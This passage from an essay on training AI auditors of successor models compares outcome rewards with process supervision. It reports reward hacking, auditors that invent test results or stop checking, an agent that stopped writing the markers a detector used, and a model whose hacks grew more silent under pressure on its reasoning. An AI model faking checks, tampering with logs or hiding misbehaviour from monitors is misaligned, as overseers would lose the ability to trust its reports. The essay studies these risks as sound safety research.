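TIPS hardly works if the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct output only the labels and the verdict, which shortened its responses from about 1,830 tokens (word fragments) to 48. Training then raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points and made its verdicts 5.6 points less accurate. When the model reasoned first, training raised the score by 13.9 points. Two earlier methods that also learn from results, but score the steps without written reasoning, reached only 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 examples.

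One reason is that training needs attempts that differ. Without written reasoning, the model gave almost the same response every time it judged a solution. When every attempt in a group earns the same score, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. Written reasoning lets attempts differ in what they check, so training can reward some over others.

### How much the reasoning must reveal about the steps

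Fan and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much a model's reasoning must reveal about the steps if its verdicts are accurate. They measure information in bits. The uncertainty about a fair coin toss is 1 bit, and the uncertainty about an event with a 5% chance is 0.286 bits. The bound is

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*_e) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

- *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) is the information that the written reasoning, *Z*, adds about which steps are valid, *Y*. *R* stands for what the model has already taken in from reading the solution.
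- *H*(*D* | *R*) is the difficulty of the verdict, meaning the uncertainty about the correct verdict, *D*, before the model starts reasoning.
- *H*_b(*P*_e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability *P*_e, the share of verdicts that the model gets wrong.
- *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*) is the uncertainty about the correct verdict that remains for someone who knows exactly which steps are valid.

The reasoning contains at least as much information about the steps as the difficulty of the verdict, minus the verdict error and what the steps leave undetermined.

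The proof starts with the model's uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning, *H*(*D* | *R*). After reasoning, at most *H*_b(*P*_e) remains, which is small if the model gets few verdicts wrong, so the reasoning must have supplied at least the difference. Some of that information may be about the verdict but not about any step. This part can't exceed the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if all the steps were known, so subtracting that uncertainty gives a minimum for the information about the steps.

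Suppose the verdict has a difficulty of 0.9 bits, the model gets 5% of verdicts wrong, and the steps leave 0.1 bits undetermined. The reasoning then contains at least 0.9 − 0.286 − 0.1 = 0.514 bits about the steps. If the steps leave 0.6 bits undetermined, the minimum falls to 0.014 bits. The model's verdicts are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second case that accuracy guarantees almost nothing about how much the model checked.

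The last term measures *step-outcome coupling*, which is how much the final result depends on whether the individual steps are correct. Coupling is tight in maths, where an answer is usually right if every step is valid. It is looser in agents' work, and Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains there to this. An agent may fail without taking any clearly wrong step, because it skipped a necessary action or gathered too little evidence.

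For a successor, the steps are the changes that produced it. Coupling is tight if the successor is defective exactly when one of the changes contains a fault, such as a line of code that deletes the wrong file. It is loose if the changes are harmless separately but harmful together, or if the developer forgot a safeguard. The programs that remembered a user's permission also had loose coupling, since the edit was sound until somebody changed the rules. So when the likely defects are confined to single changes, rewarding correct verdicts should more reliably teach an auditor to examine the changes.

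### A correct verdict without a located fault

Even a sizeable minimum doesn't mean that the model knows which step is wrong. A ten-step solution has eleven possible answers on ProcessBench, one for each possible first error and one for no error. If all eleven are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. Reasoning that shows only that the solution contains an error can meet a minimum of 0.514 bits. A model might do this by solving the problem itself and comparing its answer with the one given, without checking any of the steps.

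In one of Fan and colleagues' training runs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved rapidly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to predict that a solution was wrong without properly locating the error. A version of the same model that had previously learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved on both measures. The reward was the same in both runs, so whether it taught checking depended on how the model already tended to reason.

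A developer who watched only the verdicts would have seen the first model improve throughout. Fan and colleagues recommend ending training when verdicts no longer improve and responses become shorter. This requires no marked steps, and they report that it reduced the problem in their experiments. Developers could also have people check a small sample of the faults an auditor locates, which would reveal any decline more directly.

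### Why rare defects undo the reward

The maths experiments rewarded correct verdicts on solutions that were often wrong, whereas only 2% of the successors in the running example are defective. The uncertainty about an event with a 2% chance is 0.141 bits, so the verdict's difficulty can't exceed that. An auditor that always answers "clean" is wrong 2% of the time, so the verdict error is also 0.141 bits. This makes the bound zero, as it should be for an auditor that checks nothing.

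However, an auditor may be checking even when the bound is low. The careful auditor, which catches 90% of defects and rejects 5% of clean successors, gets 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.1% of its verdicts wrong, which corresponds to a verdict error of 0.291 bits. Subtracting this from 0.141 gives a negative number, so the bound guarantees nothing. But if the auditor had no hint before it started reasoning, its catch and false-alarm rates imply that the reasoning supplies at least 0.065 bits about whether a defect is present, nearly half of the available 0.141. The bound is lower because it uses only the overall error rate, without separating missed defects from false alarms.

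The reward has the same flaw, with worse consequences. At a defect rate of 2%, always answering "clean" earns the point 98% of the time, while careful auditing earns it 94.9% of the time. A developer who rewards correct verdicts on ordinary successors would train a careful auditor to stop checking, even if checking took no effort. With these catch and false-alarm rates, careful auditing earns more only when over about 5.3% of successors are defective.

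It would also be hard to train such an auditor back into checking. If it answers "clean" every time, its attempts at auditing a given successor all get the same score, so the method TIPS uses doesn't adjust the auditor, even when the successor is defective.

The developer can avoid this by planting defects, as later experiments with trained auditors do. If half of the successors are defective, always answering "clean" earns the point only 50% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the careful auditor. The difficulty of the verdict rises to as much as 1 bit, and the careful auditor's verdict error is 0.384 bits. At the full 1 bit, its reasoning must contain at least 0.616 bits of information about the steps, minus any uncertainty about the verdict that the steps leave unresolved.

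The best argument for rewarding correct verdicts is that the developer can reward the right agent without reading transcripts. When the developer plants defects in successors, an agent that really checks gets more reward than one that only pretends to check or one that does nothing, as soon as it catches its first defective successor.

But neither the reward nor the bound covers audits that nobody scores. The bound describes a model's reasoning on the kind of examples used to measure its errors. It doesn't show that the model will reason the same way when it sees no sign of a test, which is the third condition for careful auditing. A model that checks because it expects a score would still satisfy the bound.

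### Whether results require more data than steps

An audit may involve fifty tool calls and earn a single point at the end, so the learner has to discover which calls deserved credit. Theorists have proved results that point in opposite directions on whether this takes far more examples than feedback on every call, because they make different assumptions.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from results needn't be much harder than learning from feedback on each step. They assume that every step has its own reward and that the result is the sum of these rewards. A learner with records of past attempts can then look for step rewards whose sums match the recorded results, and use them as if somebody had supplied them. The number of records their theorem requires grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the steps requires up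 to eight times as many records, which is far from exponential growth.

The obvious danger is that errors cancel. The learner might overrate one step by 5 points and underrate a later one by 5, so the sum still looks right. Jia and colleagues show that these errors can't go unnoticed if the records often pass through the same intermediate situation. Attempts that reach that situation in different ways also continue differently, so a mistake about the earlier steps won't always be offset by a matching mistake about the later ones.

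Their result therefore depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the recorded attempts represent what the trained agent will do. For example, a task might have ten steps with two options at each, where the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. An agent that chooses at random takes each option half the time, so the records cover every option well. But it follows any particular sequence of ten choices only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Jia and colleagues need the records to cover only single choices, which is much easier than covering whole sequences.

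Language models can lose this advantage. A model's current situation includes everything it has read and written so far, so two attempts that differ at the start never reach the same situation later. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for a common way of training language models that treats each token as a step. Covering the last choice then requires covering the whole sequence, which in the example raises the coverage requirement from a factor of 2 to 1,024. A summary of the facts that matter for an audit, such as which files the agent has read and which tests failed, might restore some overlap between attempts.

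In TIPS, the model produces new attempts as it learns instead of relying on old records. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and again find that rewarding results works almost as well as rewarding steps when coverage is favourable. But they construct two-step tasks in which the number of attempts needed to learn from results grows exponentially with *d*, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the number grows roughly with *d*². Rewarding results may therefore work poorly even for short audits.

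### How the signal about an early check fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about long processes. The problem is to tell from final results alone whether an early step was good or bad. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the signal, so if *k* steps follow, the number of results needed is at least proportional to 1/η^*k*, which grows exponentially with *k*.

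A simple case shows how quickly this happens. Suppose work is either good or bad, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. After 20 steps, work that started good is good 56% of the time, and work that started bad is good 44% of the time. By the rule of two standard errors used earlier, telling the two apart takes about 130 results from each starting condition. After 50 steps, the chances are 50.3% and 49.7%, and telling them apart takes about 75,000 results from each.

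Emadi calls the greatest distance at which a given number of results can still reveal the quality of a step the *critical horizon*. It is roughly

ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η),

where *n* is the number of results and Δ² measures how much the good and bad versions of the step differ at first. With a million results and Δ² at 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of results in the first case adds fewer than seven steps.

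Running the same audit many times doesn't help much either, because attempts with the same starting point tend to share mistakes. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred attempts give about as much information as five independent ones. In Emadi's test with a language model on school maths problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and further attempts stopped adding information once the total was equivalent to 2.2 independent attempts.

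### Which assumptions fit successor auditing

Emadi attributes the conflict between his result and that of Jia and colleagues to coverage. He argues that in long processes where any step may fail, the gap between the recorded attempts and the ones that matter grows exponentially, so their guarantee no longer applies. His lower bound also concerns a tester who uses only the final results, while their learner can study the recorded steps too.

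Jia and colleagues also ask a different question from Emadi. They ask how much reward the trained agent will earn, while Emadi asks whether anyone can tell a good step from a bad one. When an early step hardly affects the result, its quality is nearly impossible to judge, but an agent that gets it wrong also loses hardly any reward. That is reassuring only if the developer cares about nothing but average results. A check that matters for one successor in fifty has little effect on the average, but the developer still wants the agent to do it.

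They also differ on how steps combine. Emadi assumes that one bad step spoils the whole result. An agent that performs each of 100 steps correctly 99% of the time gets 99 steps right on average, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Audits often work like this, because an agent that reads nine files carefully and skips the one with the defect will reach the wrong verdict. A developer can bring the task closer to Jia and colleagues' assumption by planting several defects and rewarding the agent for each one it finds.

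How well each theory fits depends mostly on which result the developer rewards.

| Condition that makes learning from results easier | Reward for the verdict on a successor with a known status | Selection on the lineage's later results |
|---|---|---|
| The result comes soon after the check | Yes, at the end of the audit | No, later edits and audits come in between |
| Credit for separate steps adds up | Partly, if each defect found earns points | Rarely, since one missed defect can ruin the lineage |
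| The examples cover the situations that matter | Yes, if the developer plants enough varied defects | Poorly, when 2% of successors are defective |
| The result reveals the truth about the successor | Yes, for the planted defects | Only once the damage appears |

Rewarding the verdict thus adds an inspection between the check and the lineage's eventual fate. Emadi analyses such inspections in factories. In a process with 50 stages, 10,000 tested items, η at 0.85 and Δ² at 0.2, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so tests at the end can't reliably reveal faults in the earliest ones. A single inspection halfway through puts every stage within the horizon of a test. In a lineage, scoring the verdict shortens the distance between a check and its test far more, from several generations to one audit.

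A developer can shorten it further by giving the learner complete audits to imitate. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares learning from whole chains of reasoning with learning from final answers alone, assuming that a single rule of limited complexity produces every step. When the learner sees the whole chain, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the chain's length. When it sees only the answers, the number may stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between. The worst case is therefore much milder than Emadi's, but imitating complete audits requires somebody who can already produce careful ones.

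All these theories assume that the results are correct, apart from random noise. If a successor has a defect that the developer doesn't know about, the developer will reward an auditor that accepts the successor and penalise one that finds the defect. More examples of this kind would only make the auditor better at overlooking such defects.

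## What process supervision rewards and who can judge it

Someone who reads an audit can recognise a sound argument for a defect the developer didn't know about, and reward the finding, which a score based on the verdict would penalise. This is a good reason to supervise the process, but researchers use "process supervision" for three different practices, which would reward different things in an audit.

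### Step labels, procedures and approval

In research on maths, process supervision usually means labelling each step of a solution as right or wrong. In an audit, such labels would reward sound inferences. If an auditor concludes from a passed test that the successor never leaks passwords, a labeller would mark that step as wrong, because the test covers only some situations. But a labeller can mark only the steps that an agent took. In the review jobs that Smyth and colleagues set, agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines, and a labeller would have no step to mark for those omissions.

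To fill this gap, the developer can reward the auditor for following a procedure. The developer lists what every audit must include, such as reading each changed file and running the standard tests, and gives credit for each item that appears in the transcript. Gritta and colleagues' checklists worked much like this. An auditor that skipped these steps would lose credit, but one that went through them only for show would not.

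The remaining practice leaves the method to the agent and rewards each action according to how promising it looks to an overseer. *MONA* (2025) sets out a version of this, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can earn reward through its later effects, so an agent might learn to weaken a test at the start of an audit in order to report a pass at the end. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

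*r*^I + *r*^A

at each step. Here *r*^I is the immediate reward, and *r*^A is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Nothing that happens afterwards changes the reward for the action, so weakening the test gains the agent nothing unless the overseer approves of weakening it.

In the running example, a careful audit lowers the score by 3 points now, and its benefit comes in later generations. Under MONA, the association time is effectively zero, because the agent gets no reward for its successors' results. But if the overseer expects a careful audit to save the lineage 5 points and adds 5 points of approval, the agent gains a net 2 points immediately. The overseer's forecast takes the place of a long association time, so an overseer who underrates a check will train the agent to skip it. The agent can also still choose actions that look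 better to the overseer than they are. *MONA* presents this as a worthwhile trade, since reward hacking within a single step is easier to address than a plan spread over many steps.

Step labels and approval are both called "process supervision", which has caused confusion about what the developer gets to see. The name suggests that somebody can follow how the AI reaches its conclusions, which is true of step labels but not required for approval. An agent could reason in private for five hours and then propose a single test, and the overseer would judge only the proposal. Approval does require that the agent can't affect the outside world during those five hours, and that training never rewards it for the later results of its actions. So a developer who adopts "process supervision" to make audits readable could end up with a method that leaves most of the reasoning hidden.

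Judging one action at a time can also be a lot of work. Whether the 40th test in an audit is worth running depends on what the first 39 showed, and an overseer who doesn't know those results may have to redo much of the audit to learn them.

### What step labels achieved in maths

The two best-known experiments on step labels are now mainly of historical interest. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One version learned to imitate complete human-written solutions, which supervises the steps. Another learned by reinforcement learning from whether its final answers were correct. When each version answered by majority vote over many attempts, the error rates were similar, at 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for reinforcement learning.

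The researchers then had people check the reasoning behind correct answers for mistakes. The checkers found mistakes in 11.4% of the correct solutions from the version that had imitated people and in 19.8% of those from the version that had learned from answers. A developer who compared only the answers would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first wrong step in each. The researchers trained one judge on these labels and another on whether the final answers were correct. Each judge then chose the best of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 competition problems. The judge trained on steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the judge trained on answers and 69.6% for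 a majority vote. The two judges had learned from different sets of solutions, but training on steps also gave better results in a smaller comparison that removed this difference. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on the judges' scores, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to score well with a judge of steps.

Since then, rewarding final answers has become the standard way to train models to reason. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, solved 92.3% of the GSM8K problems. Uesato and colleagues' best system, built on a model ten times larger, solved 87.3%. Most of that progress probably comes from better starting models, so it is weak evidence about which kind of reward is better. Human step labels have also become less necessary, since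 TIPS showed that a model can learn to find faulty steps from verdicts alone. In the 2022 study, two models gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate but differed widely in how often their reasoning was wrong, and this is the result that still matters for auditing.

### Ought's argument for supervising the process

The case for supervising steps has always rested on more than accuracy. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* makes that case mainly on grounds of safety. Ought was the research organisation that developed Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific literature.

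It starts from the fact that many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, making policy and doing research on AI alignment, don't produce results in time for anyone to learn from them. People still trust some work of this kind. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, even though they had no record of similar telescopes. An audit for a defect that would appear five generations later also has to be judged before its results are known. However, process supervision requires dividing a long task into short ones that make sense separately, so that people can demonstrate or judge each one. Reading a changed file is one such short task, but deciding whether six individually harmless changes are dangerous together is much harder to divide.

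Ought then argues that capable systems will eventually game any measure of results, because these measures record whether things seem good and can't fully capture whether they are good. If people understand what every component does and why it works well, they don't need the measure. This argument supports systems with understandable components more than it supports rewarding steps, since a score for a step also records only how good the step seems to whoever scores it.

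The next premise is that both approaches tend to become entrenched, but optimising for results does so more strongly. A team with a well-divided system can nearly always raise its score by tuning all the parts together, after which no part has a clear job any more. Ought concedes that such end-to-end training wins "at least according to any one metric". It also describes a weaker tendency towards process supervision, in which one component of the system rejects changes that would make the others harder to understand. Finally, Ought considers it undecided which approach will prevail. It concludes that developers should learn to supervise processes before they urgently need to, because by then optimising for results may be too far ahead.

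The concession about metrics supports a serious objection, which is that labels for good steps train auditors to check the way the supervisor thinks is best, and the supervisor may not know the best method. Suppose the developer rewards auditors for reading every changed file. One auditor instead runs the old and new agents on 10,000 random inputs and reads only the code behind the cases where they behave differently. It might find more defects but still lose points for skipping files. Ought acknowledges that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained from end to end outperformed hand-designed systems of separate parts.

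That history is weaker evidence where nobody can measure the result. Researchers could tell that the end-to-end systems recognised images better by comparing their answers with the correct labels, and no such labels exist for undiscovered defects. A developer can also make the rubric less rigid by rewarding checks that achieve their purpose, whatever the method, such as by crediting any good evidence that the successor hasn't lost abilities. But then the judge has to recognise good evidence from an unfamiliar method, which takes more expertise than ticking off files.

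### Scoring how an agent handles evidence

Developers can avoid prescribing a method by scoring how an agent forms its beliefs. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, proposes giving agents research questions and scoring how they update on evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. Graders don't need to know the answers, but they might reward agents for sharing their views. Clymer therefore suggests questions on which graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoids ones such as whether guns should be legal. The developer would then train several agents under slightly different conditions and ask the whole group important questions, including whether to deploy a new model.

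An auditor's updates can be scored numerically if the developer knows how reliable the tests are. Suppose that 2% of successors are defective, and that a test fails 60% of defective successors and 5% of clean ones. When a successor fails, the probability that it is defective should rise from 2% to

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%.

A grader can mark down an auditor for dismissing the failure or for treating it as proof. If the successor also fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability should rise to about 75%. If it instead passes the first test, the probability should fall only to about 0.9%, so an auditor that declares it safe because of that pass has overstated the result. The performer, which never reacts to test results, would do badly if its verdicts had to match its stated probabilities.

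Stated uncertainties are harder to score. If the password test used only short conversations, a good auditor would say that long ones remain untested. But an auditor that attached the same twenty caveats to every report would often include the right one too. A grader could give credit only for uncertainties that affect what the auditor does next, for example by leading it to run a longer conversation or lower its confidence.

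Clymer grants that agents trained this way may learn to make their reasoning appear reasonable to people, and that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned from the start. He proposes testing the plan by keeping everything after 2020 out of the training data and seeing whether the agents can forecast events and rediscover important results. Developers could test auditing in a similar way, by giving an agent past successor models and only the information available at the time, then checking whether it identifies defects that were discovered later.

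A commenter on the post raised the further difficulty that the research critics call "slop" has subtle flaws, which make it hard to tell from good work. Clymer replied that agents trained to improve their work would learn to find such flaws insofar as people can identify them. That condition is the central problem for successor auditing, because developers want AI auditors mainly to find what people miss.

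### An example rubric

The invented rubric below combines the practices described so far. Each item is worth one point. The right-hand column shows how the performer would do on a clean successor.

| Item | Who can judge it | Does the performer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads every changed file | A program | Yes |
| 2. Runs the standard tests and reports the results correctly | A program | Yes |
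| 3. Names the faults that this particular change could cause | Someone who knows the system | Yes, if it has learned to write plausible lists |
| 4. States in advance which results would lead it to reject the successor | Any careful reader | Yes |
| 5. Investigates unexpected results until it can explain them | Someone who knows the system | Yes, if there are none |
| 6. Names the important gaps in its checks | Someone who knows the system | Yes, if it has learned which caveats graders like |
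| 7. Investigates further or changes its verdict when the tester turns a pass into a fail | The tester | No |
| 8. Rejects the successor once the tester has planted a defect in it, and accepts it without the defect | The tester | No |

The performer gets six points out of eight, so a developer who trained on the total would reward it as if it had done most of what a careful auditor does. Items 3, 5 and 6 come closest to describing good auditing, but a fluent writer can satisfy them without auditing well. Item 4 is more useful than it looks, because if an agent promises to reject a successor that fails the password test and then accepts it anyway, the contradiction is visible in the transcript.

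Only the last two items reliably expose the performer, and both require the tester to intervene. Item 8 actually rewards the verdict. The developer could make these items a condition for any credit, so that tidy paperwork can't make up for failing them. Each intervention requires another audit, but the developer could intervene in only a random sample of audits, as long as agents couldn't tell which audits were in it.

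### How well experts and models judge research

Grading items 3, 5 and 6 requires good research judgement. No widely used benchmark measures how well people or models grade successor audits, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures a similar skill by testing how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. An overseer who approves an auditor's next test before seeing its result has a similar task on a smaller scale.

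Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

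The 77% is approximate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate compares scores from researchers who may have seen only one of them. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The test was also small, and with 92 pairs each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the best models on general tests of agents, which suggests that doing well on those tests doesn't guarantee good research judgement.

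If an auditor's reward came from such a judge, the judge's errors would slow learning. If those errors are independent and the expert labels are correct, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two ways of checking is better is roughly proportional to 1/(2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the judge's accuracy. This value is 25 at 60% accuracy and 3.4 at 77%, so learning from the model's judgments would take about seven times as many comparisons as learning from the experts'.

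Some of the models' errors leaned in the same direction, though, and more comparisons can't correct errors of that kind. The models, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models still justified their choice that way 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, in a test of only 18 pairs. A judge of audits with the same habit might prefer an audit that thoroughly addresses the developer's stated worry over one that finds a defect nobody had asked about.

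Of the experts' disagreements, 17% arose because one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Experts who graded items 3 and 6 of the rubric would probably disagree for similar reasons, and an auditor would then learn the views of whoever happened to grade it.

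It is also unclear how good the experts' considered judgement would have been. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes for each, before the discussions. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that this gave either the people or the models enough resources for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better, so a model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes have been right.

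### Letting results limit errors in step scores

Agrawal and colleagues combine the two kinds of reward by using step scores only when the model can learn nothing from results. In the training method they build on, which TIPS also uses, this happens whenever every attempt at a problem fails. Before training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one set and 82.9% of those in a harder set.

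Their method, VeriGate, therefore works as follows.

1. If some attempts give the right answer and others don't, the model learns only from the answers.
2. If every attempt is right, the model learns nothing from the problem, which it can already solve.
3. If every attempt is wrong, a separate model scores the steps, and these scores guide the training.

In the last case, VeriGate credits each step with a total of its own score and the scores of all later steps. Suppose the steps of one failed attempt score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and those of another score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The opening steps have the same score, but the first gets a total of 1.9 and the second gets 1.3, because the later steps in the second attempt scored lower. VeriGate then subtracts the average of all six totals, about 0.82, and divides by their standard deviation. If the model learns a style that raises every total by the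 same amount, the subtraction cancels the gain.

The comparison on the smaller model shows why the answers need to stay in charge.

| Training reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| The same, but only when every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |
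| VeriGate without the restriction to failed groups | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

Using step scores alone hurt performance badly, and restricting them to groups in which every attempt failed recovered nearly all of the loss. The gain over using final answers alone was much smaller. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, but these figures average relative gains, which are large where the starting score is low. Averaged directly over the six test sets, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one.

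A second model, which had played no part in the training, also scored the steps. The model trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 from the judge used in its training but only 0.03 from the independent judge. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models almost always got the final answer wrong on these hard problems, so the judges were mostly scoring failed attempts. Still, the narrower gap suggests that VeriGate's model had learned less about what one particular judge scores highly.

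A developer could train auditors the same way on successors with planted defects. The careless auditor in the running example catches 10% of defects, so eight attempts will all miss a given defect 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In those cases the auditor learns nothing from a reward for the verdict, but a rubric could favour attempts in which it opened the right file or questioned an odd test result. Once some attempts catch the defect, the reward depends only on the verdict.

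VeriGate would not help with clean successors. An auditor that accepts all of them gets every verdict right, so the method treats the problem as solved and ignores the steps, even if the auditor never ran a test. VeriGate would also rely on the rubric for the defects that the auditor finds hardest, where there is no correct verdict to reveal that the rubric has rewarded the wrong attempt. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched answer correctness fairly well on easier maths problems but much less well on the hardest set, where many correct solutions got low scores.

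## How supervising the process can teach the appearance of checking

Whoever scores the steps of an audit works from a record of the agent's tool calls, written reasoning and final report. The agent produces most of this record itself, so if training rewards a good record, the agent may learn to produce one without doing the checks it describes.

### The argument from records

The worry rests on three premises.

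1. The supervisor sees a record of the checking, not the checking itself.
2. An agent can produce the same record without checking.
3. When two behaviours earn the same score, training favours the one that takes less effort.

If all three conditions hold, rewarding the record trains an auditor to keep reporting checks it no longer does. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when GenProg passed a sorting test by returning empty lists.

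The first two premises are true of an agent's report, which is entirely its own text. They are less true of a tool log if the surrounding software writes the log and the agent can't edit it, because a file's contents appear in such a log only if the agent opened the file. This protection disappears once the agent can interfere with the log, as agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for. Even a secure log shows only that the agent opened the file, and the agent may have ignored what was in it.

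A supervisor can also rerun the tests that an auditor claims to have run. This works less well than it seems to, because an invented result is often correct. Take the test from the earlier example, which fails 60% of defective successors and 5% of clean ones, and suppose that it always gives the same result for the same successor. With 2% of successors defective, an auditor that writes "passed" without running the test will be right

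0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.4 ≈ 94%

of the time. Now suppose that the careful auditor's 3 points of effort are spread over 20 such tests, so inventing one result saves 0.15 points. The supervisor reruns 5% of the tests and deducts 10 points for every result that doesn't match. An invented pass then loses 0.05 × 0.06 × 10 = 0.03 points on average, so inventing it pays.

The calculation changes if the auditor must report something it can't guess, such as the successor's exact output on a random input. Inventing an output then loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average and saves only 0.15, because practically every rerun exposes the invention.

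Some steps are hard to fake because the agent needs their results later. If a test program releases the second half of its inputs only after receiving the correct outputs for the first half, an auditor can't finish without running the successor. An auditor that reports a password leak can also be required to include a conversation in which the successor leaks a password. Clean successors are harder to handle this way, because an auditor that searched hard and found nothing has no more such conversations to show than one that never searched.

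### Whether training favours the easier behaviour

In the training method that TIPS and VeriGate use, two attempts in a group that earn the same score get the same adjustment, however much work went into them. Effort makes a difference only if the training includes something like a time limit or a penalty for long answers.

Even without a time limit, invented checks have an advantage because real ones can go wrong. If each of 20 checks has a 1% chance of crashing or timing out, an honest auditor completes the full list only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time, while an auditor that makes up its results always completes it. Suppose a complete list earns 1 point and an incomplete one earns nothing. In a group of four honest and four invented audits, the average score is about 0.91. Training then discourages the honest audits, which on average score about 0.09 below that, and encourages the invented ones,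 which score about 0.09 above it. Honest tests also produce odd results that need explaining, and a grader may prefer a tidier report.

However, training can reinforce only what an agent tries. A model that has learned from engineers' writing that tests have to be run may never invent a result during training, which leaves no such behaviour to reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) observes that discussion of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and it introduces a method for measuring the pressures responsible. The argument from records can't show by itself how strongly training favours the easier behaviour, so this has to be measured in each case.

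### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

Google has described a case in which training improved a model's record of its behaviour much more than the behaviour itself. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This happened in a small existing training run that played no part in any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon.

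Google gives three measurements, each of something different.

- *How often the model used words about hacking.* This fell by 61% over the course of training, relative to where it started.
- *What share of its reward hacks it carried out silently*, without mentioning them. This rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% at the end.
- *How common the features associated with reward hacking were in its solutions.* This rose by 26%, again relative to the start.

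The 61% drop is in hacking words, whether or not the model went on to hack, while the silent share covers only actual hacks. The model mentioned 888 of every 1,000 hacks at the beginning and 636 at the end, a fall of 28%, so hacking words fell much more than openly acknowledged hacks. The model may have used fewer such words about each hack, or written less about hacks it considered and rejected, but the figures are not enough to tell.

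They also don't give the total number of hacks. If that number rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then every 1,000 hacks at the beginning became 1,260 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 112 to about 459. A supervisor who counted hacking words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

In a comparable run after Google had stopped making the reasoning visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned in 2025 that strong pressure from a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour.

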